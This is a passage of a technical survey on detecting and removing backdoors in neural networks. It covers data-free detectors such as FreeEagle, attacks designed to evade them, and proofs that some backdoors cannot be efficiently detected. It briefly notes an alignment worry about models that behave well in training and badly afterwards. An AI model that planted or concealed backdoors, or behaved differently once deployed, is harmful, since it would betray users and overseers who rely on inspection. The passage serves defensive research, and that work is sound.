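In one backdoored network, the logit of the target class rose by at least 600 for each of ten images, while in a clean network no logit rose by more than 10. The patterns recovered from backdoored networks often had the shape of the real trigger, though sometimes in another colour or position, while those from clean networks looked like noise. On ten backdoored and ten clean models, DF-TND had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 with noise images. This is a rough estimate, because ten models of each kind give only 100 pairs to compare.

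The result also depended on how well the backdoor worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data and measured the effect on both the attack and the detector:

| Poisoned data | Attack success rate | ROC-AUC of DF-TND | ROC-AUC of DL-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.82 |

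DL-TND is a companion method for defenders who have at least one clean image per class. For each class, it searches for one change that works on all images from other classes, and for a separate change to each image. In a backdoored network, both kinds of change tend to exploit the backdoor, so they produce similar activations. The table suggests that clean images help noticeably only when the backdoor is weak.

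### Where DF-TND fell short

Three years later, Fu and colleagues tested DF-TND on a much larger set of models. They used its published code and default settings, with thresholds chosen to flag about 5% of clean models. It detected 76% of the class-agnostic patch backdoors in ResNet-50 models, 23% in GoogLeNet models and none in VGG-16 models. Flagging models at random at the same false-positive rate would have found a few per cent.

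Fu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow better reconstruction of the input image. This fits the patch results fairly well, but depth can't be the whole explanation, because DF-TND found 23% of the blended backdoors in a network with only seven layers, compared with 8% in GoogLeNet and none in VGG-16.

Class-specific backdoors were even harder to detect. DF-TND found between 0% and 19% of those with a patch trigger. A noise image contains none of the source-class features that these backdoors need to activate.

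### Why a backdoor shows without its trigger

FreeEagle does not try to reconstruct a trigger. It looks for a side effect that the backdoor may have on inputs without one.

A network can only classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as "speed limit" if the square's features outweigh those of the stop sign. According to Fu and colleagues, the classifier part strengthens the influence of the trigger features and suppresses that of the source class's ordinary features. They expect the network to still classify a clean stop sign as "stop", but to give "speed limit" a higher posterior than the other wrong classes. The difference can be tiny in absolute terms, for example 0.01 for the target class and 0.00001 for another.

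Ordinary training does little to remove such a trace. The loss on a clean stop sign is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to "stop". If p is 0.98, the loss is the same whether "speed limit" gets all of the remaining 0.02 or splits it equally with "warning". So the link that the poisoned images created between a stop sign's ordinary features and "speed limit" may partly survive training.

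The trace is hard to see in real photographs because some show their class's features much more clearly than others. Fu and colleagues therefore replace photographs with a dummy representation for each class, a set of made-up features that the classifier part strongly associates with that class. This removes the need for data and makes the classes easier to compare.

The method examines the features of every class in turn, so it does not assume that the trigger works on all of them.

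### Where to cut the network

The defender first has to decide where the feature extractor ends and the classifier part begins. If the cut is too close to the input, the earlier layers may not have extracted the trigger's features. If it is too close to the output, an attacker can more easily hide the backdoor in the layers before it.

For networks with up to 30 layers, Fu and colleagues recommend cutting the network around the middle. They cut VGG-16 at the eighth layer and a seven-layer network at the fifth. For larger networks, they recommend cutting around the tenth layer. In ResNet-50, the "classifier part" therefore contains about 40 of the 50 layers and does most of the image processing.

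### Making up features for each class

For each class c, the defender starts with random features h and adjusts them to minimise:

L(g(h), c) + 0.005 ‖h‖

Here g is the classifier part, whose weights stay fixed, and L is again the cross-entropy. The second term is 0.005 times the L2 norm of h, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Without this second term, the search could keep making the features larger until the posteriors of all other classes were practically zero. Features with a norm of 10 add 0.05 to the total, about as much as the cross-entropy when class c has a posterior of 95%. The term therefore limits how close class c's posterior gets to 1, which leaves some probability for the other classes. FreeEagle's score depends on how that probability is divided among them.

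The made-up features must also be possible outputs of the earlier layers. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the cut comes directly after a ReLU, no image can produce negative features there, so the defender sets any negative value in h to zero after each step.

The search starts from random values, so its result varies between runs. The defender runs it twice for each class and averages the results.

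### From posteriors to a score

The defender now feeds the features of each class through the classifier part and writes the posteriors into a table with one row for each class whose features went in and one column for each class that could come out. The diagonal holds the posteriors of the intended classes, which are high in any network. The defender sets these to zero because only the wrong answers matter. For an invented network with three classes, the table might look like this:

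| Features made up for | Posterior of "stop" | Posterior of "speed limit" | Posterior of "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Warning | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Column average v | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

The "speed limit" column has the highest average because the features of both other classes lean towards it. A class-agnostic backdoor with "speed limit" as its target should produce this pattern.

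To measure how far the highest average stands out, Fu and colleagues borrow from the box plot, a standard way of displaying outliers:

M = (max v − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the column averages. About a quarter of the averages lie below Q₁ and about a quarter above Q₃. When there are five averages in ascending order, Q₁ is the second and Q₃ is the fourth. The following table shows the calculation for three invented models with five classes each.

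| Model | Column averages v, in ascending order | Q₁ | Q₃ | M | Distance of M from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong backdoor | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 27 | 26 |
| Weak backdoor and two similar classes | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

In the model with the strong backdoor, the target class has a far higher average than the rest, and M is high. In the model with the weak backdoor, M is lower than in the clean model. Two of the weakly backdoored model's classes have high averages, one because of the backdoor and the other because it naturally resembles another class. The second class raises Q₃, so the target class no longer stands out.

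This can happen with CIFAR-10, where the features of a dog also give "cat" a raised posterior. Fu and colleagues found that a backdoored model could then score lower than a clean one. They therefore treat low scores as suspicious too, and use the distance from a typical clean score as the final measure:

M′ = |M − C|

The constant C is 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

M cannot be negative, because the largest average is always at least Q₃. On colour images, a suspiciously low M therefore gives an M′ of at most 1, while M′ has no such limit when M is high. The correction flags low scores only if the threshold is below 1, which requires most clean models to have an M between 0 and 2.

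Similar classes can also cause a false alarm. If the last model in the table had no backdoor and the target's average were 0.02 instead of 0.12, the model's averages would be 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.11, and M would be 8. The clean version would look more suspicious than the backdoored one, because the formula treats one class's lean towards another the same way whether it comes from an attack or from the two looking alike.

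### How FreeEagle compared with other detectors

Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle on 4,736 backdoored and 800 clean models. The models classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures, German traffic signs (GTSRB) or photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. All were trained on images with standard augmentation, which makes random changes such as cropping and altering contrast.

The FreeEagle paper compared its method with DF-TND and four detectors that need data: STRIP, Neural Cleanse, ABS and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). ANP is a repair method that the paper adapted into a detector. The adapted version slightly disturbs the neurons and flags the model if accuracy on clean images drops sharply.

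The table gives the lowest and highest true-positive rates for patch triggers across the four data sets, at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Method | Data supplied | Class-agnostic patches | Class-specific patches | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle | None | 97–99% | 71–89% | 18–1,058 |
| DF-TND | None | 0–76% | 0–19% | 13–106 |
| STRIP | 128 clean images and one with the trigger | 44–97% | 0–10% | 2–5 |
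| ANP | Training and test data | 83–99% | 28–71% | 28–77 |
| Neural Cleanse | All training data | 75–100% | 0–23% | 1,913–36,124 |
| ABS | 128 clean images | 37–71% | 35–56% | 4–291 |

FreeEagle's clearest advantage is on class-specific backdoors. It also found 70% to 84% of those with blended patterns or photo filters, and did better than every other method in each of these settings.

Defenders with data had good alternatives to FreeEagle for detecting simple class-agnostic backdoors. Neural Cleanse found every patch backdoor in the traffic-sign models with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, STRIP found 92% of blended-pattern backdoors and FreeEagle found 73%. But STRIP's result is of little use to someone inspecting a model before deployment, because the test supplied STRIP with an image containing the real trigger.

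Two tests used triggers made of ordinary image content. When the trigger was a meadow in the background, FreeEagle found 62% of the backdoored models, and the next best method, ABS, found 31%. For composite triggers, FreeEagle found 86% and ANP found 90%.

Class-specific backdoors were still harder for FreeEagle to detect than class-agnostic ones, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the trigger being less dominant. Averaging could also contribute. If the features of one class out of 43 raise the target's posterior by 0.2, the column average rises by only 0.005, compared with 0.195 if the features of all 42 non-target classes do so. But averaging can't be decisive, because FreeEagle had its best results for class-specific backdoors on the traffic-sign models, which have the most classes.

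### One threshold for all models

These figures come from tests that treated each data set and type of network separately. A platform receives a mixture of models, so Fu and colleagues also pooled all their models and applied a single threshold. FreeEagle then found 65% of the backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 4%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, ANP found 33%, Neural Cleanse 28%, ABS 21%, STRIP 14% and DF-TND 11%.

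Averaging the separate results, weighted by the number of models in each setting, gives FreeEagle a true-positive rate of about 83%. Using a single threshold therefore lowered its rate by about 18 percentage points. ANP's rate fell even more, from about 61% to 33%. Scores that are normal for one type of network are evidently suspicious for another, even though the formula divides by the spread of each model's own column averages.

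A rate of 65% is still useful for a method that needs no images. But if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, FreeEagle would wrongly flag about 60 clean models for each backdoored one it caught.

FreeEagle's running time per model depends mainly on the number of classes and the size of the network. It took about 18 minutes to check a traffic-sign model, while Neural Cleanse took ten hours. DF-TND was faster than FreeEagle on every type of model because it does not repeat its search for each class.

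### No images, but still reference models

FreeEagle needs no images to calculate a score, but the defender still has to know which scores are normal. In each test, Fu and colleagues set the threshold using a random 30% of the clean models and 30% of the backdoored ones, then tested the method on the rest. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Each data set had 200 clean models, so they used about 60 of them to set each threshold for a single type of model.

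They chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean models in this group. This choice depends only on the clean models' scores, so a defender could make it the same way without any backdoored models. But the design did draw on backdoored models for the finding that low scores can be suspicious too.

A fixed threshold would avoid the need for reference models, but the usual one for box plots would not work here. It counts a value as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above Q₃, which corresponds to an M above 1.5, and clean models that classify greyscale images normally score about 1.5.

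When Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested FreeEagle and several other methods on their own models using thresholds from earlier papers, detection was extremely poor. They therefore set new thresholds for these methods using 30% of their clean and backdoored models. For *BARBIE*, their own data-free detector, they used only clean models to determine the normal range of each measurement.

On these grounds, Zhang and colleagues class FreeEagle as requiring knowledge of the attacker and BARBIE as not requiring it. The difference may be smaller than this suggests. They set FreeEagle's threshold to detect as many backdoored models as possible while keeping the false positive rate below 5%, and they could have done that using only clean models.

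Needing no images and needing no reference models are separate properties, and a method can have one without the other:

| Method | Images needed to inspect a model | Reference models used to design or calibrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images | None, because it uses a fixed threshold |
| MNTD | None once its queries are ready, but clean data to train the reference models | 4,096 per task |
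| Universal Litmus Patterns | None | 800 for CIFAR-10 |
| FreeEagle | None | About 60 clean models per data set, plus backdoored ones |
| BARBIE | None | About 60 clean models per data set |
| Head random probing | None | 85 clean and 485 backdoored models in total |

This matters to the platform because training clean reference models takes data. FreeEagle itself needs no images, but a platform with no images of a rare disease can't get the full benefit because it can't train 60 clean models for diagnosing that disease. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms could get clean models from trusted third parties or use models they already hold, which is realistic for common tasks and standard networks. For an unusual task, the platform would have to use a threshold from other kinds of model, and the pooled test shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

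New thresholds do not always solve the problem either. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* retested FreeEagle and DF-TND with thresholds tuned for each data set and network type. FreeEagle found only 35% of the backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 12.5%, and DF-TND found 7% at a rate of 9%. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a study of more than 30,000 models, reports that existing data-free methods fail on most pre-trained models.

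### Few classes, and training without augmentation

FreeEagle compares each class with the others, so it works less well on models with few classes. It detected 99% of the class-agnostic blended backdoors in traffic-sign models, which have 43 classes, but only 73% in CIFAR-10 models, which have ten. The two sets of models also had different architectures, so the number of classes may not explain the whole gap.

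The formula fails for tasks with very few classes. With two classes and the usual interpolation for quartiles, M is always 0.5, unless the two column averages are equal, in which case it is undefined. With three classes, M cannot exceed 1. Suppose the averages are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.50, so that one class clearly stands out. The quartiles are then 0.015 and 0.26, and M is about 0.98, almost exactly the score that FreeEagle treats as normal for colour images.

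Fu and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. For tasks with two classes, they propose using the difference between the highest and lowest average, but they did not test this. They also argue that defenders have less need for data-free methods in such cases, because it is easier to collect a few images of two classes than of many. ABS, for example, needs only one clean image of each class. This argument is weaker for private data. A model that decides whether a patient has a rare disease has only two classes, but images of the disease may still be hard to obtain.

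FreeEagle is also less reliable when the backdoored model was trained without augmentation, especially if the backdoor is class-specific. Fu and colleagues give no figures for this. They argue that omitting augmentation would also harm the attacker, because it makes the backdoor less usable and the model less accurate on its ordinary task. However, an attacker who controls the training can choose to accept these drawbacks.

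### Attacks designed to evade FreeEagle

Fu and colleagues tested two ways an attacker who knows about FreeEagle might try to hide a backdoor. Both tests used class-agnostic backdoors with patches, blended patterns or photo filters as triggers.

In one test, the attacker shaped the posteriors during training so that the target class would stand out less. The true-positive rate fell only slightly, from 99% to 93% on traffic signs and from 88% to 82% on CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates between 3% and 5%.

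The other test placed the backdoor in the early layers and trained the later ones on clean data. When the backdoor was entirely before FreeEagle's cut, the true-positive rate fell to 44% on traffic signs and 43% on CIFAR-10, as expected, since FreeEagle examines only what comes after the cut. But the backdoor also stopped working, and its attack success rate on traffic signs dropped to about 5%.

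The attack worked better when the backdoor extended into layers behind the cut, but FreeEagle could detect more of it there. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle's true-positive rate was then 67% or 76%, depending on how far the backdoor extended. Fu and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between a backdoor that works and one that stays hidden, and that the defender should cut the network early.

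The CIFAR-10 results suggest that an attacker could make detection considerably less likely without confining the backdoor to the earliest layers. FreeEagle missed 12% of the ordinary backdoored models in this test, but between 24% and 33% of those whose backdoor extended past the cut. Neither test included class-specific backdoors, which FreeEagle detects less reliably even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it.

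## 2022 to 2024: what can be proved about detection

Fu and colleagues could test FreeEagle only against attacks they had thought of, and every other experiment described so far has the same limit. A detector that passes its tests may still miss a backdoor that nobody has tried yet. From 2022, several groups looked for proofs instead, and first asked whether any detector could catch every backdoor.

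### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected in a reasonable time, provided that standard assumptions of cryptography hold. In their setting, the attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from one trained honestly. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

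The results differ in what the defender can see and which models they cover:

| Defender's access | Models covered | What no efficient test can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | Find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Full description of the model, and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
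| Full description of the model, and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one | Sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern involving few variables, is hard |

The result in the first row is a problem for trigger inversion, because finding an input on which the two models differ is infeasible even with the backdoored model's weights. The weights could still reveal that the network contains something unusual, since this type of backdoor is not designed to be hidden from someone who inspects them.

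In the other two cases, no efficient method, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights. The attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training. A customer who specified the data and the training program, and verified that the contractor used both, would still be exposed unless they also checked the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

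Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reached a similar conclusion without cryptography. They asked whether one detector could work for every combination of clean data and poisoned data, even if it knew the exact distribution of the clean data and had the whole training set. If N is the number of training examples, |X| the number of different examples that could possibly occur, β the permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions, and α the detector's probability of error, then N must be at least roughly:

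√(β |X| ln(1/2α))

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images, |X|, is about 10^7,398, and the training set would need roughly 10^3,699 images. With fewer images, every detector misses the required error rate on some attack. This limit doesn't apply if clean and poisoned examples never overlap. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attacker, but they stress that detection can still work in specific situations.

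### A game with a random trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions that guarantee a defender will do well. Because of the 2022 theorem, they had the defender decide whether a given input activates a backdoor, rather than judge the model on its own. STRIP performs the same task on a running model. Here the "trigger" is a complete input, not a pattern that the attacker can add to many images.

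Let F be a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
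4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender, who has a full description of the function and can draw further random inputs, accepts or rejects.

The class is defendable with 95% confidence, for example, if some method wins at least 95% of the time against every attacker.

The order of the steps matters because an attacker who saw x* before choosing f could sometimes make detection impossible. Suppose that F consists of combination locks, each of which opens for exactly one of a million codes. The attacker could use the lock that opens for x* as the original and a lock with some other random code as the backdoored version, which would remove an existing backdoor instead of adding one. In both cases, the defender would receive a lock with a random code and an unrelated input that does not open it, and could only guess which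 version it was.

This trick fails when the attacker has to commit to f first. A random trigger almost never opens the original lock, so the trigger must open the backdoored lock, and the defender can reject any input that opens the lock.

### VC dimension and the defender's chances

Whether a defender with unlimited computing time can win depends on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

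One example is the class of functions that return yes for all numbers between a lower and an upper limit, and no otherwise. On the points 3 and 7, suitable limits produce all four combinations: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. But on 3, 5 and 7, no limits produce yes-no-yes, because any range that contains 3 and 7 also contains 5. The same is true of any three points, so the class has a VC dimension of 2. The locks have a VC dimension of 1, since no lock opens for two codes.

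If d is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but may do no better than guessing if ε is around 1/d or larger.

The second half of this result is easier to see. Suppose the attacker picks d points on which F can produce every combination of answers, makes those points equally likely as inputs, and chooses the original answers at random. For any trigger among these points, F contains a function that differs from the original only at that point. The change affects 1/d of the inputs, and the new function does not look abnormal.

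### Why a vote catches the trigger

The defender's method is to predict what the function should answer on the suspicious input from its answers elsewhere:

1. Draw a sample of random inputs and record the function's answers.
2. Use a learning method to predict the answer on the suspicious input from this sample alone.
3. Repeat with many fresh samples.
4. Reject the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

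If a sample contains none of the inputs that the attacker altered, every output in it matches the original function. The prediction then estimates f(x*), which differs from the backdoored function's output, f*(x*).

Larger samples make the predictions more accurate but are more likely to include an altered input. Christiano and colleagues use a sample size of about m = 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains an altered input. At this size, a known learning method has an average error of at most d/m.

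Suppose that d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Then m is about 200,000 and the average prediction error is at most 0.5%. Because the samples are independent, the majority vote removes the errors due to altered inputs, but not those that recur because a particular input is hard to predict. The bound on the average error means that at most 1% of inputs can be predicted wrongly more than half the time. A random trigger is unlikely to be one of these inputs, though an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one. Allowing for both kinds of error, the proof guarantees that the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

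Although rarer backdoors are harder to find by testing a model on random inputs, they are easier to catch in this game. This is because the defender already has the suspicious input, and a function that changes its answer on very few inputs must be unusual within its class.

### When the defender's time is limited

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so no defender could use it on a large problem. If the class has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, and the vote still works. Every class that can be learned efficiently can therefore also be defended efficiently.

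Being able to defend a class of functions does not imply being able to learn it. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. Learning this class is impossible, but defending it is trivial because the attacker has no valid backdoored function to choose. The paper acknowledges that the example is contrived.

Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no property of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to follow the suspicious input to its leaf and reject the input if that leaf is unusually deep. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

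At least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs follow any given path with k checks. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k₁ in the original tree and k₂ in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that passes both sets of checks, which is at least a fraction 2^−(k₁+k₂) of all inputs. For a backdoor to affect at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the trigger must therefore reach a leaf at depth 30 or more in at least one of the trees. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep. So the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, where the defender can see it.

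This method examines how the function computes its answer, without running it on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and consider them promising, but have few examples. Their interest comes from AI alignment, where a model might behave well in training and badly afterwards even without an attacker. In that case the trigger may not be random, and because learning caused the problem, a defence based on learning could reproduce it.

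Efficient defence is impossible for general Boolean circuits, which can represent any computation of reasonable length. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. Even when given the complete circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, because the backdoor changes the circuit's output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the input length in bits. It is not known whether efficient defence is also impossible for shallow circuits.

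### Triggers and natural features

All these results compare a backdoored function with an original one. A company that has only a training set may not know what the original would have been. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these data were biased towards "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. A tennis ball had a similar effect without any tampering, because of the pictures ImageNet contains for that class.

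Suppose an attacker pastes hats onto photographs of cats, while someone else happens to collect photographs of cats in hats, and the two data sets are identical. A detector that sees only the data must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. More data or computing power would not help. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore argue that every detector needs an assumption about what distinguishes an attack from ordinary data.

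Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let g(k) be the average output of a model on examples with a certain feature when exactly k other training examples have that feature. Here "output" means how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength is the effect of one more such example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples. With none in the training set, the model rarely gives triggered images the attacker's label, and with all of them it usually does, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. A feature stronger than the backdoor would make a better trigger, so a defender would have reason to worry about it too.

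The detector looks for the examples that share this feature:

1. Train many models, each on a random part of the training set.
2. For every training example, estimate how much the presence of each other example raises the model's output on it.
3. Search for groups of examples that raise one another's outputs far more than the rest of the data does.
4. Score each example by how often it appears in such groups, remove those with the highest scores and train a new model.

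If the assumption holds by a sufficient margin and the estimates are accurate, the poisoned examples provably form the best group. Finding that group exactly would take too long, so in practice the search is approximate.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their defence against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two to three percentage points. In one of these tests, accuracy on triggered images was about 14% with the spectral signatures defence. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones, did slightly better than the new defence on six of the attacks but clearly worse on one of the other two.

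The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Half of the poisoned examples were enough to establish the backdoor, so adding more had no effect and its measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but the team used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to diagnose it. The method also required training 100,000 small models per attack.

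### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when a backdoor can't be detected, a defender may still be able to make it harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no damage if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 but gives a wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate 30 + 50, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 30 + 17, then 50 − 17, then the sum of the two results. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An error planted at 30 + 50 has almost no effect, because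 the user hardly ever asks the program for that sum directly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. For a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates from the answers. Suppose the correct output is 2x + 1 and the attacker has made the model answer 0 at x = 10, but the model answers 7 at x = 3 and 11 at x = 5. The line through these two answers gives 21 at x = 10, which is correct. Repeating this with new random points and taking the median result protects against occasional points where the model is wrong.

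When inputs have many dimensions, the defender has to choose the points at which to query the model so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average is then almost always accurate at those points, whatever the attacker did to the suspicious input. An older defence averages the model's answers on slightly altered copies of the input. It lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all the nearby inputs.

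The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables n, whereas training a new linear model would take a number of examples proportional to n. However, the corrected answers can be less accurate, because small errors at the random points can grow by a factor proportional to n. For another family of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

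This does not contradict the undetectability theorem, because the defender never learns whether the model had a backdoor. The method needs only the model's answers and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model. It does require that the model be accurate on average, which the defender can test, and that the correct outputs have a known simple structure, which the attacker cannot influence. In the game defined by Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs but not the trigger.

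### From the theorems to trained image classifiers

The white-box theorem of 2022 covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which excludes most image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) claims that backdoors can be made white-box undetectable in standard image classifiers if sparse PCA is hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks, but only under three restrictions, including that the first layer is random and stays fixed during training.

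These theorems show that certain backdoors can escape detection, but they don't show that the usual ones do. An attacker who only poisons the data may be unable to hide a backdoor as well. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, an efficient defender can reconstruct the rule that activates it. The defender needs as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used, and can then repeat the attacker's training. But the result is about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a model has no triggered examples.

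The positive theorems are also of little use for image classifiers. If a class of networks had a VC dimension of ten million, the guarantee for the voting method would beat guessing only for backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 300 million. The guarantee also assumes that the trigger is drawn at random, but an attacker chooses a trigger such as a yellow square. The known methods for removing backdoors without detecting them do not apply either, because a photograph's label is far from a linear function of its pixels.

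An attacker can also defeat particular detectors without cryptography. In tests of *BadBone* (2026), an attack on pre-trained image models, Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six backdoored models clean, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

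## 2024: tensor decomposition and TEN-GUARD

Practical detectors only have to catch the attacks that people use, so work on them continued despite the lack of guarantees. One idea, in the tradition of TrojAI, is to compare many models to find patterns that the backdoored ones share. *TEN-GUARD*, by Hossain and Oates, does this with tensor decomposition, a family of methods used in fields such as chemistry and brain imaging.

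A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension, a table has two and a stack of tables has three. Suppose a defender runs 50 images through each of 40 models and records 100 features per image. Each model then produces a table with 50 rows and 100 columns, and the 40 tables form a tensor of 200,000 numbers.

Decomposition approximates such a tensor with a few patterns. One pattern might link certain images to certain features and be strong in models 3, 8 and 21 but weak in the others. If the defender knows that models 3 and 8 have backdoors, they have reason to suspect model 21 too.

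### From one table to many

Principal component analysis (PCA) works on a single table. It finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The top singular vector in the spectral signatures method is the first of these directions, and in the example given for that method it accounts for about 73% of the variation (22 out of 30). Keeping only the leading components leaves a defender with fewer numbers and usually less noise.

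Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a mixture of separate sources and tries to recover them. Suppose two microphones record two voices, s₁ and s₂, as x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. Then (x₁ + x₂)/2 is one voice and (x₁ − x₂)/2 is the other. ICA has to find these combinations from the recordings alone, without the mixing formulas. It looks for sources that are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other. PCA only makes its components uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If both voices are equally loud, the two recordings are already uncorrelated, so PCA can leave the voices mixed.

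Independent vector analysis (IVA) extends ICA to several tables at once:

Xₖ = AₖSₖ

Here Xₖ is the table for model k, the rows of Sₖ are its sources, and the mixing matrix Aₖ determines how much of each source goes into each row of Xₖ. Sources within a model should be independent of each other, but each should be related to the same-numbered source in the other models. Each set of same-numbered sources is a source component vector.

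*Tracing Evolving Networks Using Tensor Factorizations vs. ICA-Based Approaches* (Acar, Roald and colleagues, 2022) describes how IVA estimates a matrix to undo the mixing in each table. IVA chooses these matrices to make the source component vectors as independent of one another as possible, while allowing dependence within each vector. Running ICA separately on every model would produce sources in an arbitrary order, so the defender would not know which ones to compare.

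### PARAFAC2 and a small example

IVA gives each model its own mixing matrix. PARAFAC2, a form of parallel factor analysis, instead assumes that the patterns across the rows are the same in all models. Roald, Schenker and colleagues (2021), in *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes*, write it as:

Xₖ ≈ ADₖBₖᵀ

The columns of A are patterns across images, and all models share them. Dₖ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries give the strength of each pattern in model k. The columns of Bₖ are the corresponding patterns across features, which can vary between models. (The raised T means that rows and columns swap places.) A simpler method called CP uses the same B for every model, so only the strengths of the patterns can differ between models.

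The following invented tensor has three models, two images and three features:

| Model | Features of image 1 | Features of image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 0 | 6, 8, 0 |
| 2 | 8, 6, 0 | 16, 12, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 6, 8 | 0, 12, 16 |

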